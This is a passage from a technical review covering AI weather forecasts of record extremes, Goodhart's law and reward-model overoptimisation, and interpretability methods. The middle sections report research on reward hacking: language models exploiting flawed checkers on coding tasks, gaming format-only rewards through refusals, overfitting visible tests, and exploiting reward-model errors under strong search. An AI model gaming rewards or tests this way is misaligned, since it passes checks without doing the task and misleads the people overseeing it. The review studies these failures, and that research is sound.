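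Van Velthoven and colleagues make the same general objection to the assessment by Zhang and colleagues. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) also make it in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, and add that HRES simulates only one possible future, so it does not average over outcomes.

That difference explains why HRES forecasts records more often, but it does not fully explain why HRES forecasts were closer on the days when records were broken. Suppose each HRES forecast were a random draw from the same range of possible outcomes that the AI model averages. The draw would be unrelated to what happened, so on the days 10 degrees above normal, the average HRES forecast would be 9, the same as the AI model's. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was above the average of the centre's other physics-based simulations in more than 80%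 of heat records, whereas a random draw would be above it about half the time. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage, such as better information, a warm bias, or a closer match to the data used to check it.

### Missed records and false alarms

HRES forecasts too many heat records. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the global assessment's first author, compares HRES with operational AI models for 2022. The table converts the paper's rates into numbers per 100 observed heat records, pooled over forecasts one to ten days ahead.

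| Model | Records forecast | Correct | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 152 | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 82 | 18 |

A test that includes only days when a record was broken leaves out HRES's 99 false alarms. Biegert and colleagues also found that HRES was generally the best on such a test. On a measure that also counts false alarms, it did considerably worse than all the AI models in longer forecasts. However, that measure penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, which favours models that seldom forecast extremes.

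The researchers separated how much information a forecast contains from how well its values are calibrated, and found that most of the difference between models was in calibration. Forecasts from HRES and the AI models contained roughly similar amounts of information about records, though Pangu-Weather's contained the least. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated every model in the same way and found GraphCast and FuXi more informative than HRES in most settings, including at record thresholds.

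Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by also comparing HRES with GraphCast on events that both models forecast as records, whether or not a record followed. HRES still had smaller errors. It also missed the fewest records, and for a city deciding whether to open cooling centres, a missed heatwave may do far more harm than a false alarm.

### Which data count as the truth

A forecast's measured error also depends on which estimate of the actual weather is used. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues checked the AI models against ERA5, the dataset the models were trained on. They checked HRES against the analysis its forecasts start from. This is common practice, but Van Velthoven and colleagues show how much the choice of dataset matters. They repeated the test for two-day forecasts in 2020 on a coarser grid, using ERA5 to identify the heat records and then measuring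 the errors against each dataset.

| Typical error on heat records (°C) | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Against the HRES analysis | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |

Each dataset favours the models connected with it. When each model is checked against its own dataset, HRES has an error of 0.87 and GraphCast 1.42. That is below HRES's error of 0.96 on all weather, which suggests that some of these events were not extreme in its own analysis. When the HRES analysis is also used to identify the records, HRES's error rises to 1.16 and GraphCast's to 1.80.

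The original assessment included a test with the HRES analysis as the common reference, and HRES performed best there too, but this reference favours it. Its advantage on wind is more robust, because in the repeated test it had the smallest error on observed wind records regardless of which dataset was used to identify the records and which was used to measure the errors.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

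Probabilistic models avoid the averaging problem by producing many possible forecasts, called an *ensemble*. If 15 of 50 forecasts exceed a record, the forecast probability of a record is 30%. Wessel and colleagues compared two such AI models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. They tested forecasts of 2022 land temperatures up to five days ahead, and counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the ERA5 maximum for 1979–2017.

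Each probability's score is its squared distance from the outcome, with a record counted as 1 and no record as 0. For three-day forecasts of record heat, checked against the HRES analysis, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble's score by 24% and WeatherGen by 21%. Depending on the forecast length, 39–45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

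Much of the gap in missed records came from a correctable fault in the physics-based ensemble, whose members were too similar and often too cool. After a standard statistical correction, the ensemble missed only 9–16% of records. The correction also improved its probability score by 14%, but both AI models still scored better.

The results here also depended on the reference dataset. ERA5 contained 622,799 records in 2022 and the HRES analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the AI models did better than the physics-based ensemble in some comparisons and worse in others. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, on which neither AI model had trained directly. WeatherNext 2 improved the score for record heat by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen by 7% and 16%. The station comparison is stronger evidence than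 a comparison with either dataset, although it shows a smaller advantage for the AI models than the HRES analysis does.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast, on heat, cold and wind in 2022. They took the records from ERA5 data up to 2021. To look further beyond these records, they raised the threshold in steps scaled to how much each place's monthly extreme varies from year to year. Their score covers both the probability and the size of an extreme, including false alarms.

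For two-day heat forecasts, the AI models improved on the physics-based ensemble by 18–34% at the old record and by 55–62% two standard deviations beyond it. This growing advantage is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it seems. Only 28 observations exceeded the higher threshold, and the physics-based ensemble had forecast such events about eight times too often. Most of the AI models' gain came from giving low probabilities to extremes that did not happen. On the 28 that did happen, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the physics-based ensemble's.

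The cold results are more convincing. There were 203 observations at the same distance beyond the record, and all four AI models did better than the physics-based ensemble on the extremes that occurred. WeatherNext 2 scored 0.38 on them, about half the ensemble's 0.74 (lower is better). For wind, two of the models lost their advantage at the highest thresholds in longer forecasts, and the small GenCast did worse than the ensemble throughout.

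### Local records and extrapolation

The probabilistic results weaken the claim that AI models in general cannot forecast beyond the record, but a local record may fall within a model's training range. When Britain first reached 40 °C in July 2022, global training data already included such heat from many other places. AI weather models often scale each variable by its global average and spread, so a temperature that is extreme for London may be an ordinary input. The transfer between oceans shows that training on similar events elsewhere can help.

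According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 in the public archive for 2022 was trained on data up to 2021. Wessel and colleagues defined records relative to the years up to 2017. If they used the same version, its training data may have included equal or higher values at the same place for some of those records.

Training with squared error mutes extremes, but this cannot explain the main result of Sun and colleagues. They trained their networks in the same way with and without strong storms, and only the networks trained without strong storms failed so badly. The probabilistic results do not contradict this finding either. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and that it remains open whether AI models can forecast tropical cyclones or rainfall more extreme than any in the historical record.

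A more direct test would be to train a probabilistic model on data without strong storms and check whether it still gives a Category 5 storm a realistic probability. None of these comparisons included this test. It would take a lot of compute, since each of the 25 FourCastNet networks took about a week to train on four high-end processors, and FourCastNet takes much less compute to train than GraphCast or Pangu-Weather.

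## What happens when something searches for extreme inputs

When someone uses a model's own score to choose inputs, the choice depends on the model's errors. Extreme weather, by contrast, occurs whether or not a forecasting model would misjudge it. Suppose a company generates 10,000 answers to a question and keeps the one that a learned judge scores highest. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it, so picking the top score selects for both quality and overrating. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

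Developers of language models search in this way with a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. They either keep the highest-scoring of n answers, called *best-of-n sampling*, or use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give higher-scoring answers. *Overoptimisation* means pushing the score so high that the quality it was meant to measure levels off or falls.

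### The best of 10,000 candidates

Suppose a score U = V + E, where V is the value people care about, E is an independent error, and both are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. U then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 10,000 normal draws averages about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of 10,000 scores averages about 5.44. V and E have the same distribution and contribute equally to the sum, so on average error accounts for half of that score, or about 2.72.

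The search is still worthwhile because its winner has an average value of 2.72, while a random candidate averages 0. Searching with a perfect score would have found a value of 3.85. With ten billion candidates, the winner's average value rises to 4.56.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal variables. The share of the excess score that is real value equals Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)). This is regression to the mean again, which researchers call *regressional Goodhart* in this setting. The score overstates the value, but a higher score always means a higher expected value, so a fall in expected value must have another cause.

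### When the error has heavier tails

One possible cause is an error with a heavier tail than the true value. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, consider how a high total of true value V and error E can arise. If V and E are standard normal, a total of 6 is about 8,000 times as likely to come from 3 + 3 as from 6 + 0, because extreme values of either part are so rare. If both densities instead fall as exp(−√|x|), 6 + 0 is 2.8 times as likely as 3 + 3. A very high score then usually comes from one extreme part, and if the error has the heavier tail, that part is almost always the error.

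For example, suppose V is standard normal and the density of large errors falls as the fourth power of their size. An answer with value v must have an error of U − v to reach the score U. For large U, that error is about 1 + 4v/U times as likely as an error of U. Averaging v with these weights gives an expected value of about 4/U, which is roughly 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.04 at a score of 100. Selecting for very high scores therefore barely raises the expected value above the overall mean of 0.

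Thomas and Kwa prove that the expected value returns to the average as selection becomes ever stronger if value and error are independent, the error has a heavy tail, and the value's tail is sufficiently lighter. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and the value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit. They call the first outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although it leaves people no worse off than choosing at random, because independent errors cannot push the expected value below average.

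### Errors that depend on the answer

Thomas and Kwa acknowledge that independence is a strong assumption. A reader of their post objects that a proxy usually fails in particular kinds of situations, unlike random noise. For example, smiles usually indicate happy people, but they would indicate nothing in a world with far more lifelike models of people than actual people.

Even light-tailed errors can make selection fail if they depend on the value. In one example from the discussion, V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The highest scores then come from mediocre answers with large errors. The discussion gives the limiting expected value as 0, but it is actually 1, because answers with V close to 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score. With either limit, the value stops rising. Removing the errors from the best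 answers therefore makes the search worse, since the value would rise without limit if every answer had the same normal error distribution.

Dependent errors can also make the result worse than a random choice. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a reward as a weighted mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and a language model produces three kinds of answer.

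| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49.95% | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Bad | 49.95% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Flattering | 0.1% | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 |

A random answer has an average acceptability of 0.50. The highest-reward answer out of ten averages 0.89, because the reward reliably separates good answers from bad ones. The highest-reward answer out of 10,000 is almost always a flattering one, so its acceptability is only 0.40. An ordinary test would barely reveal the problem, since the reward misranks only about one random pair in a thousand.

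### Limiting how far the model moves

To reduce overoptimisation, developers often penalise the *KL divergence*, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail when rewards have heavy tails.

Suppose the original model makes an error of size t with probability 1/t³, and training raises that probability to 1/t. The average reward then rises by about 1.

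| Size of the error | New probability | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1,000,000 |

The model gets the same reward with a smaller and smaller KL divergence by making its rare errors more extreme, while nearly all its answers stay the same. The theorem shows only that such models exist, and training may not find them. If the rewards were standard normal, raising their average by 1 would require a KL divergence of at least 0.5. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are independent and light-tailed and value is unbounded, weakening the KL penalty makes the value of the best policy grow without limit.

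Kwa and colleagues also measured the rewards given by two real reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and mostly found light tails. A direct search for high-scoring text did not find a way to raise the average reward much with a small KL divergence. Producing the best text from this search in 1% of outputs would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors, but Kwa and colleagues think the errors in practice are probably not independent of the value, so their guarantee may not apply.

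An alternative, based on the last column of the table, is to limit the chi-squared divergence from the original model. In the discussion of the 2023 post, one of its authors cites a later proof by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues that this limits the gap between proxy and true reward, provided the two correlate well enough under the original model. But it also prevents a model from learning good behaviour that the original model almost never showed.

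### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score. It first rose and then fell, following these curves:

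best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are fitted constants. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where R is α²/(4β). If β halves and α stays the same, the peak is twice as high and occurs at four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

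Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the language model could optimise against them for longer before the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to *extremal Goodhart*, in which the search moves answers outside the reward model's training range. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may continue to favour length even when extra length no longer helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) similarly reports that, in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length.

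Using four times as much preference data also helped substantially, but training four times on the same data gave no improvement. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested the effect of data on newer models, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the highest gold score a proxy could reach grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. In their theory, growth is this slow because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M normal draws averages no more than √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. That limit is 3.9 for a thousand comparisons and 5.4 for a million.

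The fit is good but doesn't confirm this explanation. In the theory, a comparison gives no information about answers outside the dataset, but real reward models generalise to new answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted about equally well. Aouad and colleagues also increased M by raising the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the improvement may come as much from a wider training range as from more comparisons.

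Other recent results suggest that neither a larger reward model nor more preference data is enough by itself. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs containing a good answer and an answer written to exploit the reward. On average, the models preferred the good answer in 68–84% of pairs, but some fell below chance on particular exploits. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than some much smaller ones on most types of exploit. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that pooling existing public preference datasets led to lower benchmark scores than using a carefully selected mixture, but it did not measure overoptimisation.

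### More capable agents

Although a larger reward model gives a more accurate score, a larger agent may be better at finding the score's errors. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated settings: traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. In five of the nine cases, larger agents earned more proxy reward but less true reward, and in four of those the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size.

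In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Small agents let a car merge onto the motorway, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road. Suppose ten cars travel at 20 metres per second and slow to 17 if another joins them. The average speed is 17 if the car merges and 18.2 if it is stopped, because the other ten keep travelling at 20. Stopping the car therefore scores better on the proxy, even though its driver never completes the commute.

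Proxy and true reward correlated positively in most settings, even for the trained agents, so a positive correlation did not rule out this failure. In the Atari game, larger agents earned more true reward because the skill that raised the proxy also raised the game score. The size of the problem also depends on which reward counts as true. In the insulin task, larger agents reduced the patient's health risk, and this counts as a failure only because Pan and colleagues defined the true goal as low cost.

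Gao and colleagues found no such effect when they increased the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters. Optimisation improved the larger model less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They tested only two sizes and warned that more capable models might actively manipulate the reward.

Later tests differ on whether larger models exploit flawed rewards more. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trained models on coding tasks with a flawed checker. A model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited the checker in 8% of cases, while models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families did so in 45–50%. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite in models that answer questions about images. Their reward checked only the form of the answer and encouraged refusals. As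 the models grew from 2 to 32 billion parameters, the rate of exploitation fell from 42.6% to 18.3%, but a judge model still rated 54.9% of the largest model's answers as worse than before the reinforcement learning. When the reward also checked the content of the answer, the largest model's exploitation rate fell to 11.9% and the share of its answers rated worse fell to 26.4%.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a set of visible tests and measured how much worse their programs did on hidden ones. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden results was smaller for stronger models but never zero, and longer searches did not reliably close it. However, the hidden tests combined features that the visible tests checked separately, so the gap also includes cases where an agent tried to make those features work together and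 failed.

*EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant overall trend in exploitation over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones had lower rates, but o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates on ambiguous problems, of which there were only nine. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most of the five recent models tested exploited the reward more often as tasks became harder.

One explanation would fit most of these results. An agent has to be capable enough to find an exploit, but a more capable agent can also earn more reward without exploits, so it has less to gain from using one. Exploitation could therefore rise with capability on tasks the agent can't solve and fall on tasks it can. None of these studies varied these two factors separately, and differences in safety training could also explain some of the results.

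### Whether greater capability solves the problem

The best-known reason for optimism about what capable models learn is the alignment researcher John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*. Most details of a physical system have no effect far away, so a short summary contains nearly everything that matters elsewhere. Temperature and pressure, for example, summarise the motion of gas molecules. Wentworth argues that many kinds of learner should therefore arrive at similar concepts, including many that people use. If what people want can be expressed in such concepts, a more capable model should be more likely to learn the core feature, because that feature explains more of the data than a set of proxies does. Evidence that larger models represent the world more similarly is at best indirect support, because they could share proxies too.

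Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, makes the opposing argument, which he calls *edge instantiation*. The option that scores highest on a criterion tends to be an extreme one, and a more powerful search can reach more extreme options. A weak system maximising smiles might tell jokes, while a much stronger one might fill the available space with tiny smiling faces. Forbidding that option makes the search pick the next-highest-scoring one, which may be just as bad.

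These arguments are compatible because one is about what a model can learn and the other is about what a search does with any remaining error. In the example with flattering answers, suppose a better reward model makes them a thousand times rarer, so that they are one in a million. The highest-scoring of 10,000 answers then has an average acceptability of about 0.89, but with ten million answers this falls to 0.40 again. Greater capability therefore helps only if the reward model improves faster than the search expands. Even a model that has learned the right concept could optimise something else if the score used in training rewards a proxy for that concept.

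People's ability to judge the results matters too. Thomas and Kwa note that Wentworth disagrees with Paul Christiano and Jan Leike about whether evaluating an AI alignment proposal is much easier than producing one. If evaluation isn't much easier, human ratings will contain large errors that a strong search can find.

### When the core feature has no clear value

All these calculations assume that V exists for every input, even if nobody can measure it. Alexander (2018), in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, questions that assumption for concepts such as happiness. Happiness combines several things that usually go together, including positive emotions, satisfaction with life and a sense of meaning. People who weight them differently mostly agree about who is happy in ordinary cases but can disagree sharply about extreme ones.

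Alexander extends the argument to morality. Utilitarian, religious and rule-based views often agree about everyday actions but recommend very different futures to someone with enough technological power to choose among them. If a model learns "good" from everyday judgements, all of these views may fit its training data.

In the running example, the right answer equals c by definition, so a counterexample shows that p is the proxy. With happiness, c and p could both be components of the concept, and ordinary use may never have settled which one matters when they conflict. If it hasn't, the data don't contain the answer, and neither a larger model nor a better analysis of the same data can supply it. People could label the extreme cases, but they would then be deciding what the concept should mean there, and they might disagree.

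## Finding out which feature a model relies on

When the core feature has a clear value, researchers can test whether a model relies on it by choosing inputs on which the core feature and the proxy disagree, or by examining the activity inside the model. These methods measure different things, so their results can conflict.

| Method | What it takes in | What it returns | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
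| Conflict test | Inputs on which two features disagree | The feature that the answer follows | The model may follow a third feature |
| Removal or editing | Inputs with one feature removed or changed | The change in accuracy or output | A feature can dominate and still be dispensable |
| Linear probe | Internal activity, with labels for one feature | How well a linear classifier can read that feature | The model may not use it |
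| Intervention | A part of the network and a new value for it | The change in output | Other parts may compensate |
| Sparse autoencoder | Internal activity, without labels | A list of candidate features | It can merge features that occur together |
| Crosscoder | The activity of two models on the same text | Features they share and features only one has | Most differences may not affect behaviour |

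### Conflicts and removals

A conflict test must separate the two features cleanly. Geirhos and colleagues made their 1,280 pictures with a program that transfers the style of one picture to another, taking shapes from 160 images and textures from 48. Kim and colleagues describe this as a workaround that kept the pictures closer to natural images. But according to Burgert and colleagues, the transferred texture also carried colour and pieces of outline, so a network that named the texture's category may have been using the colour or the outline.

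A model may also follow a feature that the test's designers did not consider. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. In the training data, every acceptable string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, properly nested, and every other string had unequal numbers. The networks could therefore learn either to count brackets or to check their nesting. The conflict test used 1,000 strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers in the wrong order.

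A network that counts accepts all of these strings, and one that checks nesting rejects them all. Eighteen networks instead accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. They rejected about 55% of the strings, a rate that on its own would suggest a mixture of counting and checking nesting. On familiar strings, the opening-bracket rule would have failed on half of the unacceptable ones, but every network scored at least 99%, so they were not using it there. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

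Removing a feature can give a different result from a conflict test. Consider a classifier that answers "positive" when 0.1c + 0.9p is above zero. Replacing p with 0 leaves 0.1c, which always has the right sign, so accuracy does not fall. But at c = 1, p = −1, the sum is −0.8, and the classifier follows p. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) makes the same distinction for images, noting that a conflict test shows which feature determines the answer when the two disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. For extreme inputs on which c and p disagree, the conflict test is more relevant.

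### Test sets that share the shortcut

Researchers can build a conflict test only for a proxy they already know about. Many instead test a model on a dataset from another source and assume that a model that relies on shortcuts will do badly there. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, using models trained on the SQuAD dataset to answer questions by selecting words from a passage.

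One known shortcut is to choose an answer close to words that also appear in the question. For each of five shortcuts, the researchers split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it could not, and calculated the relative drop in accuracy between the two groups. They then compared how the models ranked by shortcut reliance with how they ranked by accuracy on each dataset. They also trained a new model on each dataset and measured its reliance on the same shortcuts.

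| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (Kendall's τ) | Average drop for a model trained on it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2 |

A τ of 0.09 means the two rankings put a pair of models in the same order about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. For SQuAD's own validation set, the figure is 85%, so two of the five outside datasets were worse guides to shortcut reliance than an ordinary test. Choosing the model with the best score on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could mean choosing one that depended on shortcuts 23% more.

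The last column shows that the outside datasets contain many of SQuAD's shortcuts, so a model can score well on them by using those shortcuts. But sharing does not fully explain the rankings, because TriviaQA encouraged shortcuts strongly in training and was still the best guide in testing. The comparison covers only a handful of models, so the small differences between the top four datasets mean little. (Štefánik and colleagues also give 0.87 for TriviaQA in a second table.)

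A model that does well on one outside test may do poorly on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on as few as 32 to 128 sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, then tested each model on seven other datasets. One 30-billion-parameter OPT model fine-tuned on SNLI scored 86.0% on MultiNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%.

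One study measured accuracy repeatedly during training to find out whether gains on different tests go together. For each test outside the training distribution, the researchers fitted a curve that predicted its accuracy from accuracy on the training distribution, then subtracted the prediction from the measured accuracy. The correlation between these remainders for two tests is a *partial correlation*. After training on MultiNLI, the partial correlation between SNLI and PAWS was 0.78 for SmolLM with 3 billion parameters and −0.88 for OLMo2 with 32 billion. Even within the OLMo2 family, the partial correlation between RTE and ANLI changed from −0.95 at 13 billion parameters to 0.62 at 32 billion.

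Some of this variation is probably noise, because several models scored near chance on some tests and successive measurements from one training run are not independent. The method also shows only whether two scores rise and fall together during training, not whether the best final model on one test is also the best on another. The gap between 86.0% and 49.7% is simpler evidence that one outside test is not enough.

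### Accuracy inside and outside the distribution

Researchers disagree about whether a model's score on familiar data predicts its score on unfamiliar data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that the two scores rose closely together across many models and several distribution shifts. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) found that in some cases one score fell as the other rose.

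Recent results are mixed on whether a model's score on the training distribution predicts its score elsewhere. Boglioni and colleagues found that the models with the best scores on the training distribution generally did best elsewhere too, so they removed that effect before comparing tests. But the bracket networks all scored at least 99% on familiar strings, while their scores on the conflict strings ranged from 0% to 100%.

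How well scores on familiar data predict scores on new data depends on which models researchers compare. If some models are much better at the task than others, they will usually stay ahead on moderately different data. If all of them have mastered the training distribution, they differ mainly in the rule they use, which scores on familiar data don't measure. A model that scores higher on familiar data can even score lower on new data. For example, the skin-cancer classifier that relied on doctors' ink marks could beat its rivals at hospitals where doctors draw them and lose to them everywhere else.

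### Reading a feature and changing it

A linear probe can read features that the network does not use, as the earlier results from untrained networks showed. It can also read the proxy p instead of the core feature c. In the original running example, if a network's activity contains p but not c, a probe trained to predict c can still explain 99% of c's variance by reading p. Its output gives no information about c on inputs where c and p are unrelated, so researchers also have to test probes on inputs where the two conflict.

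The same ambiguity arises when interpreting single neurons. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model whose training text is one in which every doctor is male and no other men appear. One neuron makes the Spanish translation masculine. It might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would be correct, and sentences like those in the training text can't show which.

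Interventions give more direct evidence that a model uses a feature, because researchers change part of the model's activity and record the effect on its output. But Lee and colleagues list three common problems: a change can affect several behaviours at once, it can work on some inputs and fail on similar ones, and several different features can each appear to control the same behaviour.

In the bracket networks, observation and intervention can give very different results. In a transformer, *attention heads* determine how much each earlier symbol contributes to later processing. Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention separated positions where the closing brackets up to that point outnumbered the opening ones from positions where they did not. A head qualified if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings.

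Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the conflict strings. Of the networks that rejected more than half, 68% had the head. Examining a network only on familiar inputs can therefore tell us a good deal about how it behaves on unseen ones.

The researchers tested whether the heads added anything to what the training settings already predicted by measuring how often each method ranked a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. The heads did so 85% of the time, compared with 95% for the settings (depth, width and weight penalty). On networks with a combination of settings not used to fit the predictor, the settings fell to 54%, close to chance, while the heads reached 73%.

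Li and colleagues then forced every head to attend equally to all earlier symbols. Networks whose heads had attended to the violations in the conflict strings now rejected fewer of those strings, while networks whose heads had attended to the other positions rejected more. The heads attending to other positions had predicted the nesting rule while working against it. The result was the same when they instead gave each head its average attention pattern.

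Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, and the effect on those strings correlated weakly (0.24) with the effect on conflict strings. Intervening on ordinary inputs can therefore fail to reveal a part of the model that matters on unusual ones.

The researchers repeated the analysis on 79 networks that turned statements into questions, like those in the earlier unicorn example. Of these, 59 had a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary. Based on the reported rates, about 45 of those 59 followed the main-clause rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without the head. Removing the head's pattern changed the average result by less than a percentage point. The head's presence helps predict which rule a network follows, but less than in the bracket task, since about two thirds of all the networks followed the main-clause rule anyway. In both tasks, the researchers had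 two known rules and many trained networks to compare, which they rarely have for a large model.

### Lists of candidate features

Probes require someone to name a feature in advance, but a *sparse autoencoder* learns a list of features from the model's activity. It is a second network that reconstructs the activity of one layer through a larger layer in which only a few units may be active at once. Researchers hope this separates features that the model stores in superposition. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) applied one to a model that sorts news articles by topic. The autoencoder represented the 768 numbers for each token with 6,144 features, of which eight could be active at a time.

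This method has trouble separating features that fit the training data equally well. Suppose feature c adds activity along direction a, and feature p along direction b. If c and p are always equal, the total is c(a + b), which a single feature in the direction a + b can reconstruct. Using two features would make the representation less sparse without making the reconstruction more accurate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs the activity can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The text used to train the autoencoder therefore also needs examples in which c and p differ. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a "refusal" feature found in chat data did not carry over to web text, although the model was the same.

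Features can also seem important for the wrong reason. Some models have *massive activations*, a few values far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that the features whose removal has the largest effect often merely reconstruct these values, and that these features change with the autoencoder's random seed. Massive activations also distort variance explained, the usual measure of an autoencoder's quality. If they account for 95% of the variance, an autoencoder that reconstructs them perfectly and captures only half of the remaining variance still explains 97.5%. Handling massive activations separately made the top-ranked features more reproducible in the affected models.

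A *crosscoder* extends the method to two models. It is trained on their activity on the same text and learns one list of features, each with a direction in one or both models. Training tends to favour shared features because they reduce the error for both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserved some features for each model. In an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts, this usually recovered more of the 102 that belonged to only one model, but it also produced more false positives.

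In real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Chinese Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs, which varied the seed and the number of reserved features, and the American exceptionalism feature appeared in four. They also unexpectedly found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. But most of the features that the crosscoder assigned to only one model corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour. They recommend using the method to find candidates and then checking those with other tests.

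Finding a feature only in Qwen also does not show that Llama lacks the concept, since Llama may represent it differently. Because these models differ in many ways, comparing them cannot show how capacity or training range changes the features a model uses. Comparing models that differ only in size, or only in the share of counterexamples in their training data, would be more informative.

### Features at their highest values

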